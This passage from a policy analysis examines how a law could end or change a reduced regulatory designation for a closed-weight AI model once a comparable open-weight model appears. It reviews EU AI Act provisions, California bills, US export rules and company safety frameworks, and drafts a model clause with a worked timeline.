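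CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a better template for a legal test. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai had no control over the version tested. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its set-up worked. A legal test would still need to add fine-tuning, a margin set in advance and many more unseen hacking tasks.

### The cost of declaring a match too early or too late

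If the regulator declares an open model comparable too early, the reduced designation ends while closed release is still protecting people. The closed developer then has heavier duties than it should, and other developers have less reason to keep their weights private. The regulator can correct the mistake after another test, but the developer doesn't get back what it spent on the extra duties in the meantime.

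If the regulator declares a match too late, the closed developer keeps its lighter duties after much of the reason for them has gone. Attackers can use the open model either way, so the delay adds only the harm that heavier duties on the closed developer would have prevented. That could be much less than the harm the open model does.

The regulator should declare a match when its probability is greater than

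E / (E + L)

where E is the monthly cost of declaring a match too early and L is the monthly cost of declaring it too late. As an invented example, suppose an early declaration costs $1 million a month in unnecessary duties and lost protection. If a late one costs $4 million a month in preventable harm, the regulator should act once a match is 20% likely. If a late one costs only $500,000, the regulator should wait until a match is 67% likely.

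A non-inferiority test assumes the open model does not match the closed one until the evidence shows that it does, which suits a regulator who is more worried about acting too early. With 70 independent tasks and a 5-point margin, the test would fail to recognize an equally capable open model about 91% of the time. The regulator could instead assume a match unless the test shows that the open model is worse by more than 5 points, but then a model that is 20 points worse would still count as comparable more than half the time. With so few tasks, the starting assumption often affects the result more than the open model's ability does.

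Defenders need a warning before the developer needs new duties. A false alarm makes them do some hurried work unnecessarily, but a late warning leaves them thinking they still have time when attackers may already have the model. A regulator could therefore warn defenders once an open model is likely to be comparable, and wait for stronger evidence before changing the designation.

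## Finding out what existing rules already allow

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's main law on frontier AI puts a model in a lighter category because its developer keeps the weights private, so a reduced designation would be new in both places. However, a drafter could borrow from several existing rules and abandoned drafts that compare one model with others. When an equivalent model is freely available, most of the provisions that take this into account lighten the developer's duties, whereas ending a reduced designation would make them heavier.

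### How a model enters the European category

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, gives two ways for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. The first is automatic and applies to models with "high impact capabilities", which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the second, the Commission decides that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

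The automatic route does not depend on how a model is released. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Providing a model through an API, a direct download or a physical copy counts as placing it on the market.

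The developer may not have decided how to release its model when the law first applies to it. It should estimate its training compute before the main training run begins, and an estimate over the threshold starts the two-week period for notifying the Commission. A reduction granted at that point would be based on a release plan that could change before anyone used the model.

European law imposes lighter duties on some open releases than on closed ones. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the documentation that others must provide, as long as they publish the weights and make no money from the model. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk, so neither form of release lightens the duties on the most capable models.

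The best legal support for taking closed release into account is in the Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose but impose no duties. Recital 111, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, allows the Commission's thresholds to "take into account the way the model will be placed on the market". The Commission could therefore try to set a higher compute threshold for closed models than for open ones through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. But Article 51 ties that power to technological developments, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and an opponent could argue that a higher threshold for closed models has nothing to do with such developments.

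When the Commission designates a model by its own decision, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII. These cover the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, and the number of business and individual users. None concerns whether the weights are private. The user criteria could even make a closed model more likely to be designated, because the Commission presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Suppose 12,000 EU businesses use a closed model through API accounts, and another 12,000 download an equally capable open model. The closed model meets the presumption, but the open one might not, because businesses can often download weights without registering with the developer.

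### Why safeguards do not take a model out

A developer whose model is over the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer submits its arguments with the notification and must show that the model, because of its "specific characteristics", poses no systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission places the burden of proof on the developer and asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. It also strongly advises adding details of the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it will use. The further the compute is above the threshold, the harder the case is likely to be to make.

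Under paragraph 40 of the guidelines, safeguards that a developer has built or plans to build, such as filters, monitoring and bans, are not suitable grounds for leaving the category. The Commission reasons that the model still poses the risks and that the developer must keep assessing and reducing them. The developer can use the same safeguards to meet the category's duties. President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, treated safeguards similarly.

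This probably also rules out an argument based on private weights. The EU's voluntary code for these developers, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lists two forms of closed release among its examples of safety mitigations: limiting API access to vetted users, and not publishing the weights at first. If keeping the weights private is a mitigation, paragraph 40 prevents a developer from using it as a reason to leave the category. A developer could reply that closed release is one of the model's specific characteristics. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, but the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own interpretation.

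Presenting arguments doesn't suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the full duties apply from when the developer's model first met the condition. The developer can see and respond to a draft of the decision before a rejection. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties stop on the day it tells the developer. Neither the Act nor the guidelines set a deadline for this decision.

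If the facts behind an acceptance change substantially, or the developer learns that they will, it must notify the Commission again, and the Commission may withdraw the acceptance. The developer must also notify the Commission if it finds that its original information was substantially wrong or incomplete. A clause on closed release could use the same duty to cover a developer that later decides to publish its weights.

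### What an open equivalent changes in Europe

The Act already defines high-impact capabilities relative to other models, as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission expects this level to rise over time.

A closed developer gains nothing under this definition when an open-weight model catches up with its own. If the two are tied for most capable, both are among the most advanced models and belong in the category. The European test compares a model's capability with that of the leading models, regardless of what people can download, which is the opposite of reasoning from marginal risk.

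A developer may struggle to get its model out of the category even if better models appear and it is no longer among the most advanced. A model's training compute never goes down, so a model above 10²⁵ FLOP stays above the threshold unless the Commission raises it. The Act gives developers a right to ask for reassessment only if the Commission designated their model by decision. Developers whose models entered automatically because of their compute present their arguments with the notification instead.

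If the Commission designates a model by decision, its developer must wait six months before requesting a reassessment. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess the model. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the developer must wait six months from that decision before asking again.

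Suppose the Commission designates a closed model on 1 October 2026 and an open equivalent arrives four months later, on 1 February 2027. The developer can first ask for reassessment on 1 April. If the Commission reassesses the model and confirms the designation on 1 June, the developer can't ask again until 1 December, ten months after the open equivalent arrived. This procedure is too slow to work well when open models typically catch up in about six months.

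The release of an equivalent open model would be objective and new, but it might not be relevant, because the Commission reassesses a model against the criteria in Annex XIII, and none of them concerns which other models people can download. A developer would have a better chance arguing that the best models, open or closed, had moved well ahead of its own.

The Commission's broad definition of a "model" would complicate any comparison. It treats everything a developer builds on one large initial training run as a single model, however much later training changes it. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so they would probably count as one model under European law, although GLM-5.3 is far better at building attacks. An official finding that an open "model" isn't comparable could therefore be out of date after one update, so a rule that relies on such findings would have to name the version.

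### A compute threshold that may move

The European Commission can also change who belongs in the category by changing the threshold. Its *General FAQ* says it must do so when technology makes this necessary. The Commission has also explained that it could adjust the number or add more thresholds.

Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to either, although experts and EU governments had urged an update. The threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier, and tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had summarised a report on an internal note in which the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and gave lower priority to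 work on the criteria for systemic risk.

A higher threshold would remove models from the automatic route whether or not they had open equivalents. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶ FLOP, GPT-5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would no longer meet the presumption, even if no open-weight model had come near it. Changing the threshold may keep the category to a manageable size, but it is a poor way to respond to a narrowing lag between open and closed models.

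### A European duty that ends when a better open model exists

The Code of Practice contains the closest thing now in use to a rule about open equivalents. Developers can sign it to show how they comply with the Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof that they do. Its sixth commitment requires signatories to protect their models' weights from theft and unauthorised access. A model is exempt from this commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

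The exemption could save a developer considerable work. The Code's security measures include keeping a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights, encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, and checking at least every six months who has access to them. Without the exemption, a developer must keep protecting a model until it publishes or securely deletes the weights.

The reasoning behind the exemption seems sound, since a thief gains little from a model that is worse than a free one, and the developer's stronger models remain covered. The rest of the Code still applies. For example, a developer that no longer has to guard an old model's weights must still report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that the model was involved.

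The word "inferior" is hard to apply. Samwald and colleagues don't specify which capabilities matter, how large the difference must be or who should confirm it, so the developer has to make the first judgement itself. An open model that only equals the closed one doesn't trigger the exemption. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index a little over eight months after GPT-5's release, but its one-point lead was within the margin of error, so OpenAI could not have been confident that its model was inferior. Tests can also disagree, as they did for GLM-5.3, and a developer should not claim the exemption based only on the result that favours it.

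This exemption removes a precaution that no longer achieves much. That makes it a useful precedent for ending a duty when an open model arrives, but weak support for making closed developers' duties heavier at that point. Anyone who wants to end a reduced designation has to show that some other precaution has become more valuable.

### How release mode affects safeguards and reports

Outside the security commitment, the Code requires developers to take account of their "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards, and to make those safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. It also lists release strategy as a possible source of systemic risk, alongside how easily a model's safeguards can be removed and how many people might misuse the model.

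Closed developers also get some extra tasks. One suggestion for monitoring a model after release is to check for risks that outsiders can't see, such as those in the hidden reasoning of a model with private weights. The developer may also have to restrict or withdraw a model if its risks turn out to be unacceptable, and full withdrawal is practical only for a closed release.

Samwald and colleagues list market analyses of what other companies' available models can do as one way to gather background information for the risk assessment. A closed developer could use these analyses to argue that its model adds less risk because an equivalent open model is available. The Code doesn't forbid this argument, but it doesn't guarantee lighter duties as a result.

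The developer must explain in a Model Report why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, should normally have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If one of the named conditions occurs, the developer must update the report within a reasonable time.

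An open equivalent could be one of those conditions, depending on the developer's explanation. If a developer justifies its release by saying that its filters keep a dangerous capability out of most people's reach, that explanation fails once an open-weight model offers the same capability without filters. If the developer instead argues that its model adds little to the risk people already face, the open model strengthens its case. The AI Office could therefore learn early, from the Model Report, how much a developer thinks closed release reduces risk.

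The regular updates are less reliable for this purpose. A developer must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, which is close to the typical lag, but it can skip the update if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed. An unchanged closed model could therefore miss its regular review even if an open equivalent has appeared in the meantime.

### Exemptions for models no more dangerous than a safe one

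The Code also reduces duties for developers of a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares its model with a reference model that has either passed a full risk assessment or been on the market since before the Code came out in July 2025. The new model must score no higher than the reference on every relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. It also must not create materially different dangers or differ in any other way that makes it materially riskier. These developers don't need outside evaluators and can skip the regular six-month updates.

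An open equivalent must be more than publicly available to qualify as a reference. The developer needs to know enough about it to assess it fully, and a download provides the weights but often not the training data or internal test results. There must also be no good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. An open model that can build working attacks would probably fail that condition, so a closed developer couldn't use it to justify another dangerous model.

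If a reference model no longer qualifies as safe, the developer has six months to find another or take on all the duties it had avoided. This is the only transition period in the Act or the Code that begins when a comparison between two models no longer holds. Six months gives the developer time to run the missing tests. But open models usually take about six months to match a closed one, so the same transition period in a clause on closed release could roughly double the time for which a developer kept its lighter duties.

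California's legislature considered a similar exemption in 2024. Early versions of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large models, would have let a developer claim lighter duties for a model that had no greater general capability than an already exempt model and performed worse on all the relevant benchmarks. A model too small for the bill to cover could also serve as the comparison if it clearly lacked dangerous abilities. The comparison model therefore had to be considered safe, and being available would not have been enough. Because one exempt model could justify the next, a single mistake could have spread to every weaker model compared with it. Later drafts dropped the exemption, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

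### American laws on closed and open models

The following year, California passed SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the law, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes both open and closed release. The one extra duty for private weights is that a large developer must explain how it protects them from theft and tampering.

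SB 53 also limits the argument that dangerous information is already available. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model gives if people can find it in much the same form elsewhere, but the other source can't be a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A closed developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website but not to an open-weight model that gives the same answer.

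California's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It can recommend changes to the legislature but can't make them. An open equivalent of a closed model could appear weeks after one review, with the next most of a year away, and legislators would still have to act after that. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and doesn't regulate closed release more lightly.

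Federal action has so far burdened closed models more than open ones. The White House's voluntary tests reportedly leave out Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic switched off two models to comply with the export directive of June 2026, since lifted, and could do so because it still held their weights. Closed release makes a model easier for a government to control, which may be a reason to encourage it, but developers of closed models were not treated more lightly in these two cases.

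### Export controls that give way to availability

In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have adjusted automatically as open models advanced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the rule's new export controls on advanced chips and on the weights of some advanced closed models. The bureau published the rule on 13 January and required companies to comply by 15 May (Akin Gump, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, 2025). Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

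The control on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the control exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If an open-weight model had used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have been exempt despite exceeding the fixed limit, and officials would not have needed to amend the rule or hold a hearing.

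The rule had a similar moving limit for open-weight models that someone had trained further. It was 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations, or a quarter of the number used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher:

limit = max(2.5 × 10²⁵, 0.25 × C)

Here C is the number of operations used to train that model. If C were 3 × 10²⁶, the limit would be 7.5 × 10²⁵. The limit depends on C only when C exceeds 10²⁶, and below that the fixed number applies.

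Exporters could decide for themselves whether the control covered their model, using official guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. ArentFox Schiff suggested that exporters might find it hard to compare a closed model with a published one. But counting operations is simpler than testing for dangerous capabilities, provided that open developers disclose their compute.

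The rule's simplicity had a drawback, because an open model can catch up to closed ones with far less compute. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5's general score, but its training took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a limit tied to the compute of open models would not have moved. The rule is a good precedent for an exemption that takes effect automatically, but relying on compute would have missed most of the open equivalents that have appeared since.

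An older American procedure tests availability more directly. Under part 768 of the US export regulations, an exporter can ask the Commerce Department to find a national security control ineffective because foreign buyers can get the item elsewhere. The alternative must come from outside the United States, be of comparable quality, and be available in large enough quantities to defeat the control. Even then, the President can keep the control for a time on national security grounds.

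In early 2015, for example, the department found that buyers in China could already get comparable plasma etchers made by a Chinese company. These machines cut circuit patterns into silicon wafers. SEMI, a trade association for chip equipment makers, had asked for the assessment.

An open-weight model from a Chinese developer would easily meet two of the three conditions, because it is foreign and people can make as many copies as they like. The dispute would be about quality, which would have to be judged by the kind of testing that CAISI does rather than by comparing specifications, as with etchers. The procedure also depends on an exporter that wants a control removed. A closed developer would have no reason to start a similar procedure if a finding of comparability would end its lighter duties, so somebody else would have to.

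### Company policies that react to rivals

OpenAI wrote a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards its models need. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with high-risk capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

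The last condition offers little protection if the rival's model has open weights, because almost any filter is stronger than refusals that users can remove. The judgement about overall risk matters more, but it is OpenAI's own, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the answer.

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, had a comparable provision. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did so, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

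These provisions give a closed developer a reason to welcome evidence that an open model is comparable to its own, but it would have a reason to dispute the same evidence if accepting it meant losing a reduced designation. A company facing both incentives could tell its safety team that GLM-5.3 matched its model and tell the regulator that it didn't. The regulator should ask for any comparison that the company has used to justify relaxing its own safeguards.

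The table covers both the rules in force and those that governments dropped.

| Rule | Trigger for the category or change | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, automatic classification | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer notifies; Commission rules on any objection | Two weeks to notify; no deadline for the ruling |
| EU AI Act, designation by decision | Capabilities or impact equivalent to the most advanced models | Commission | Developer can ask for reassessment after six months; no deadline for an answer |
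| EU AI Act, change of threshold | Progress in technology | Commission | No fixed timetable |
| EU Code of Practice, exemption from security duties | A more capable model is free to download | Developer at first | No waiting period |
| EU Code of Practice, similarly safe models | The reference model is no longer considered safe | Developer at first | Up to six months to find another or take on full duties |
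| California's SB 53, change of definitions | Yearly review | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | First review due by 1 January 2027 |
| SB 1047, early drafts (never law) | Model no more capable than one already exempt | Developer | No waiting period |
| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | An open model's training takes more compute | Exporter, with official guidance | Takes effect by itself |
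| US export rules, part 768 | A comparable foreign item is available in sufficient quantity | Commerce Department; President can keep the control | Formal assessment, then a decision |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | No set period |

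## Writing a clause that ends or changes a designation

If a law provides only that a model's reduced designation "expires" once an open equivalent is available, the clause could be read in two opposite ways. Either the reduction ends and the closed developer has full duties, or the designation itself ends and the developer has none. Developers and regulators would each argue for the reading they preferred, so the drafter has to choose in advance.

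### What should expire

The law lightened the developer's duties because closed release kept a dangerous capability out of general reach. Anyone can now download that capability, so there is a case for ending the reduction. If it never ended, a developer could get years of lighter duties in return for a few months of protection.

However, heavier duties against misuse achieve less now than they would have earlier. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts at misuse, the developer's controls stopped 800. Suppose full duties would raise that to 900. Before the open model arrives, the stricter controls prevent 100 more attempts. Afterwards, if 70% of the people blocked switch to the open model and succeed, the stricter controls prevent only 30 more.

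The case for ending the designation is that the closed model adds little marginal risk when an attacker can download an equal open one. The regulator could then spend its time on models that have no open equivalent. The rescinded US export rule on model weights worked roughly this way. But in the same example the existing controls still prevent 240 attempts, and many of those could succeed if the developer dropped them. The developer would also no longer have to report serious incidents or oversee its own agents, and an open equivalent doesn't reduce the risks those duties address.

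It is better to drop only the duties aimed at public misuse and keep the rest. If legislators limited the original reduction to misuse duties, they no longer have to choose between the two readings, because once those duties lapse the reduction has nothing left to apply to. Incident reporting, security and internal oversight continue to apply in full, as they did from the start. Legislators who also lightened other duties should restore them at this point, since closed release was never a good reason to lighten them.

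Some misuse duties are still worth keeping. Refusing plainly malicious requests hinders honest customers very little and still stops the least determined attackers, and logs remain useful to investigators. Customer vetting and broad filters, however, can obstruct defenders, as Hugging Face found.

Under this third course, the closed developer gains from a finding that an open model is comparable, so it will seek such a finding. A premature finding would remove filters that still protect people, so the regulator should require strong evidence.

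### Five designs

Researchers have proposed several AI thresholds that change over time. Most concern which models a law should cover, but the same designs could govern a reduction for closed release.

| Design | Evidence it needs | Who acts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | A forecast of the lag | Legislators or the regulator, once | The open equivalent arrives much earlier or later |
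| Trigger when an open model is comparable | A test of both models | An evaluator, then the regulator | Nobody starts the test, or the decision takes too long |
| Threshold tied to the best open model | That model's training compute or score | Nobody, as long as someone publishes the figures | The measure misses a real match |
| Periodic review | Whatever exists on the review date | The regulator | The change has to wait for the next review |
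| Developer's request | The developer's comparison, and a check of it | The developer, then the regulator | The developer asks only when it would gain |

A fixed end date is predictable and easy to administer, and export licences already have one. In its rule on AI, BIS (2025), the US export control bureau, kept a general term of four years for licences, while emergency licences expired at the end of the month after they were issued. Four years would be far too long for a reduced designation, and even six months can be badly wrong.

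A single open release can make several end dates wrong at once. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of general capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, then 64 days old, and outscored Claude Fable 5, then 148 days old. If both closed models had held a reduction for six months from release, Fable 5's would have ended 35 days late and Fable 5.1's 117 days late.

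A trigger needs no forecast, because the duties change when an evaluator finds that an open model is comparable. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, proposed a related system for open models. The federal government would monitor the capability gap between open and proprietary models, along with other risk indicators, and use set thresholds to decide when to change its approach.

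Who makes the finding matters a great deal. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to leaving the finding to companies, as OpenAI's framework does. It also argues for committing to a concrete limit in advance, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary, and suggests halting when METR's time horizon reaches two months.

A threshold tied to the best open model moves without a separate decision on each closed model. But it is hard to word, and lawyers described the export rule's version in two ways. ArentFox Schiff read the limit as the number of operations actually used to train the most advanced published model. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes it as the minimum number needed to match that model's performance.

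Suppose the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but better methods could now match it with 1.5 × 10²⁶. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt under ArentFox Schiff's description but controlled under Perkins Coie's. Perkins Coie's version is closer to a test of capability, but someone would have to estimate the minimum number of operations needed to match the open model, which nobody has observed.

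*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) examines a threshold tied to the largest training run instead. A threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, according to the median projection. That number is steady enough for a regulator to plan its staffing around. But the threshold would miss some open models that match closed ones. If Grok 4 were the largest run, Epoch AI's estimates would put the cut-off at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than Kimi K2.5 needed to match Grok 4. A threshold based on a capability index would catch such a model, but it could move whenever the index's publisher revised its method.

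Periodic review has the most support in published proposals. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that any threshold will become obsolete, so lawmakers should make definitions quick and easy to update. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends pairing a compute threshold with a way to update it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for an agency that would approve advanced models, would let the agency raise or lower its threshold as it learned from earlier certifications.

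Legislators may worry that a regulator will use such reviews to extend the law far beyond its original scope. LawAI suggests a purpose clause that limits later changes. It could, for example, confine them to models that are the most advanced in some domain or that materially increase the risk of a named harm.

Reviews suit slow changes. Heim and Koessler think the link between compute and risk might weaken gradually, which would give a regulator time to adjust a compute threshold. Reviews are less suited to the arrival of an open equivalent, which can become available in a single day.

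A clause can let the developer, which knows its own model best, take the first step by making a request. The rescinded export rule similarly let exporters ask BIS to classify their model if they were unsure how it compared with a published one. Relying on the developer works only if it would gain from the answer, so defenders, researchers and rival companies need the right to ask too.

The most practical choice is a trigger that lets anyone request a test. A fixed date can then be the deadline for testing a model nobody has asked about, and a yearly review can update the tasks and the margin.

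### How long the status stays out of date

AISI puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months. If the regulator reviews a closed model a year after its release, an open equivalent will already have been available for

12 − 7 = 5 months to 12 − 4 = 8 months

and the model's status will have been wrong for 42% to 67% of the year.

Testing and deciding also take time. AISI published its results for GLM-5.2 in July 2026, the month after the model's release, so a test might take about a month. The decision might take another month. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's voluntary framework allowed the government 30 days to review a closed model before release.

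Both figures are optimistic. AISI wasn't making a legal finding that a company could challenge, and its study used far fewer tasks than a strict test would need. Axios also reports that the framework didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", which would lead to disputes if a company's legal duties depended on those terms.

If testing and deciding take two months, a scheduled review can change a model's status only if the open equivalent came out at least two months before the review. Otherwise the change waits until the next review. The table shows how many months the closed model's status would be out of date, assuming the review schedule starts at its release.

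| Design | 4-month lag | 5-month lag | 6-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every 12 months | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Review every 6 months | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Review every 3 months | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Trigger | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Reviewing every six months improves on yearly review only when the lag is four months. In the other cases, the open equivalent arrives after the first review, and the second review falls on the same day as the yearly one. Quarterly reviews work nearly as well as a trigger, but the regulator has to run four a year for every designated model, even those with no plausible open rival.

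A trigger loses its advantage if the decision takes too long. If the test took one month and the decision six, the status would be out of date for seven months, which is no better than a yearly review when the lag is five months. The law should therefore set a deadline for each step. Evaluators can also save time by preparing early. AISI was already planning to test Kimi K3 while it waited for Moonshot to publish the weights at the end of July.

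### Four ways to misfire, and what the remedies cost

One careless release could lower duties for every closed developer. Suppose five closed developers each prevent 240 attempts a year, and another company publishes an equal open model with no safeguards. If all five could then drop their controls, up to 1,200 more attempts a year might succeed. To limit this, the law should keep a minimum set of controls in place and apply each finding only to the closed model and the capability that the evaluator tested. A finding that an open model is good at hacking then wouldn't exempt any developer from biological safeguards. The drawbacks are that each closed model would need a separate test, and developers would have to keep some controls that stop fewer people than before.

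A company could also publish an open model to end its own duties. Some companies, such as Alibaba, already release both open and closed models. The simplest remedy is to exclude any model that the closed developer published, funded or helped to train. The regulator would then have to trace ownership and funding, which a company could hide by working through a partner. The developer would also keep duties that had become less useful because the capability was already available to everyone.

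Placing full duties on equally capable open models would be a stronger deterrent, because publishing one could then cost the company more than it saved. The White House framework has no such deterrent. Axios reports that it explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release.

Inflated benchmark results are harder to prevent if the developer that submits them benefits from the finding. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that developers can't train on most of the test. A result can also be accurate but irrelevant. The same article reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, but that benchmark doesn't test whether a model can attack a network.

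The remedy is to accept only results that an independent evaluator gets on unseen tasks. Judging by what AISI paid per task to run GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, one run of both models on 1,500 short tasks would cost about $32,000, and five runs about $160,000. Harder tasks would cost more, and paying experts to write that many new tasks could easily be the largest expense.

Finally, an update can put a closed model ahead of open ones again. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 when Kimi's weights came out, but by 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points to Kimi's 337, according to Raschka. If the lighter duties applied to every model named Claude Fable, they would cover a stronger model that has no open equivalent. A finding should therefore apply to one version, and the evaluator should test each new version before release.

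That slows updates, and it may not work for much longer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that even thresholds designed to adjust over time treat "the model" as a fixed object. Researchers are working on models that would keep learning and changing their weights, so there might be no distinct version to test. The regulator could test such a model at set intervals, but the model's status could be wrong between tests.

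### A model clause

The clause needs an exact standard for "comparable". Various versions of California's SB 1047 would have required evaluations of models with "similar capabilities" to those above the compute threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* admits this is "a bit of a fudge". The wording below is for a designation based on hacking, and its numbers are only examples.

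1. **Capability.** This clause covers a closed model that the regulator designated because it can build working attacks on widely used software.
2. **Margin.** An open-weight model is comparable if tests show, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds at least three-quarters as often as the closed model on the same unseen tasks and with the same budget. Models that the closed developer published, funded or helped to train do not count.
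3. **Evaluator.** The national testing institute runs the tests, and anyone may request one. The institute reports within 30 days of a request, and the regulator decides within another 30. If nobody requests a test within 12 months of the closed model's release, the institute tests the best open-weight model anyway.
4. **Notice.** The institute warns defenders as soon as a match looks likely. The regulator publishes its decision, which takes effect 30 days later.
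5. **Duties affected.** The developer may then stop vetting customers for this capability, stop blocking security work that could be either defensive or malicious, and stop taking special measures to guard this version's weights. It must still refuse plainly malicious requests, keep logs and ban attackers. All its other duties continue in full.
6. **Reinstatement.** The developer gives the institute 30 days to test each new version before release. If no open-weight model is comparable to the new version, the duties that lapsed apply to it from its first day. If the regulator learns that a finding was wrong, those duties return within 14 days.

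A company that had invested in open models would probably challenge the second paragraph, and "helped to train" would need a fuller definition. The fifth paragraph also depends on judgement, because a request to test a company's defences can look the same whoever sends it.

### One model from release to expiry

Suppose a company releases a closed model called Alder, and another company later publishes an open-weight rival called Birch. Both models are invented.

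| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Alder goes on sale through an API, with a reduced designation |
| 20 July | Birch's developer announces it, and the institute begins writing tasks |
| 2 August | Birch's weights come out, and a security company requests a test |
| 16 August | Early results point to a match, and the institute warns defenders |
| 1 September | The institute reports that Birch is comparable |
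| 1 October | The regulator agrees and publishes its decision |
| 31 October | The decision takes effect, and some of Alder's misuse duties lapse |
| 15 November | Alder 2 goes on sale, with those duties in force |

In the August test, Alder solved 60% of 1,000 unseen tasks and Birch solved 51%, so Birch succeeded 85% as often. If the results are independent, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 79% to 92%, and Birch passes because the whole interval is above 75%. With the same scores on only 70 tasks, the interval would have started at 63%, and Birch would have failed.

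Alder's status was out of date for 90 days, whereas a yearly review would have left it out of date for seven months, until 1 March 2028. During the 90 days, Alder's developer did some work that had become less useful, but defenders received their warning two weeks after Birch's release.

The developer gave the institute access to Alder 2 on 16 October. On a new set of 1,000 tasks, Alder 2 solved 72% and Birch again solved 51%, or 71% as many. The misuse duties therefore applied to Alder 2 from its first day on sale, while the original Alder kept its lighter duties. An update that solved just 64% would also have brought the misuse duties back, because the institute could no longer have been 95% confident that Birch was close enough.

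The company's newest model was therefore free of those duties for only 15 days. If leading developers keep releasing stronger models every couple of months, the clause will mostly lighten duties on older versions that are still on sale.
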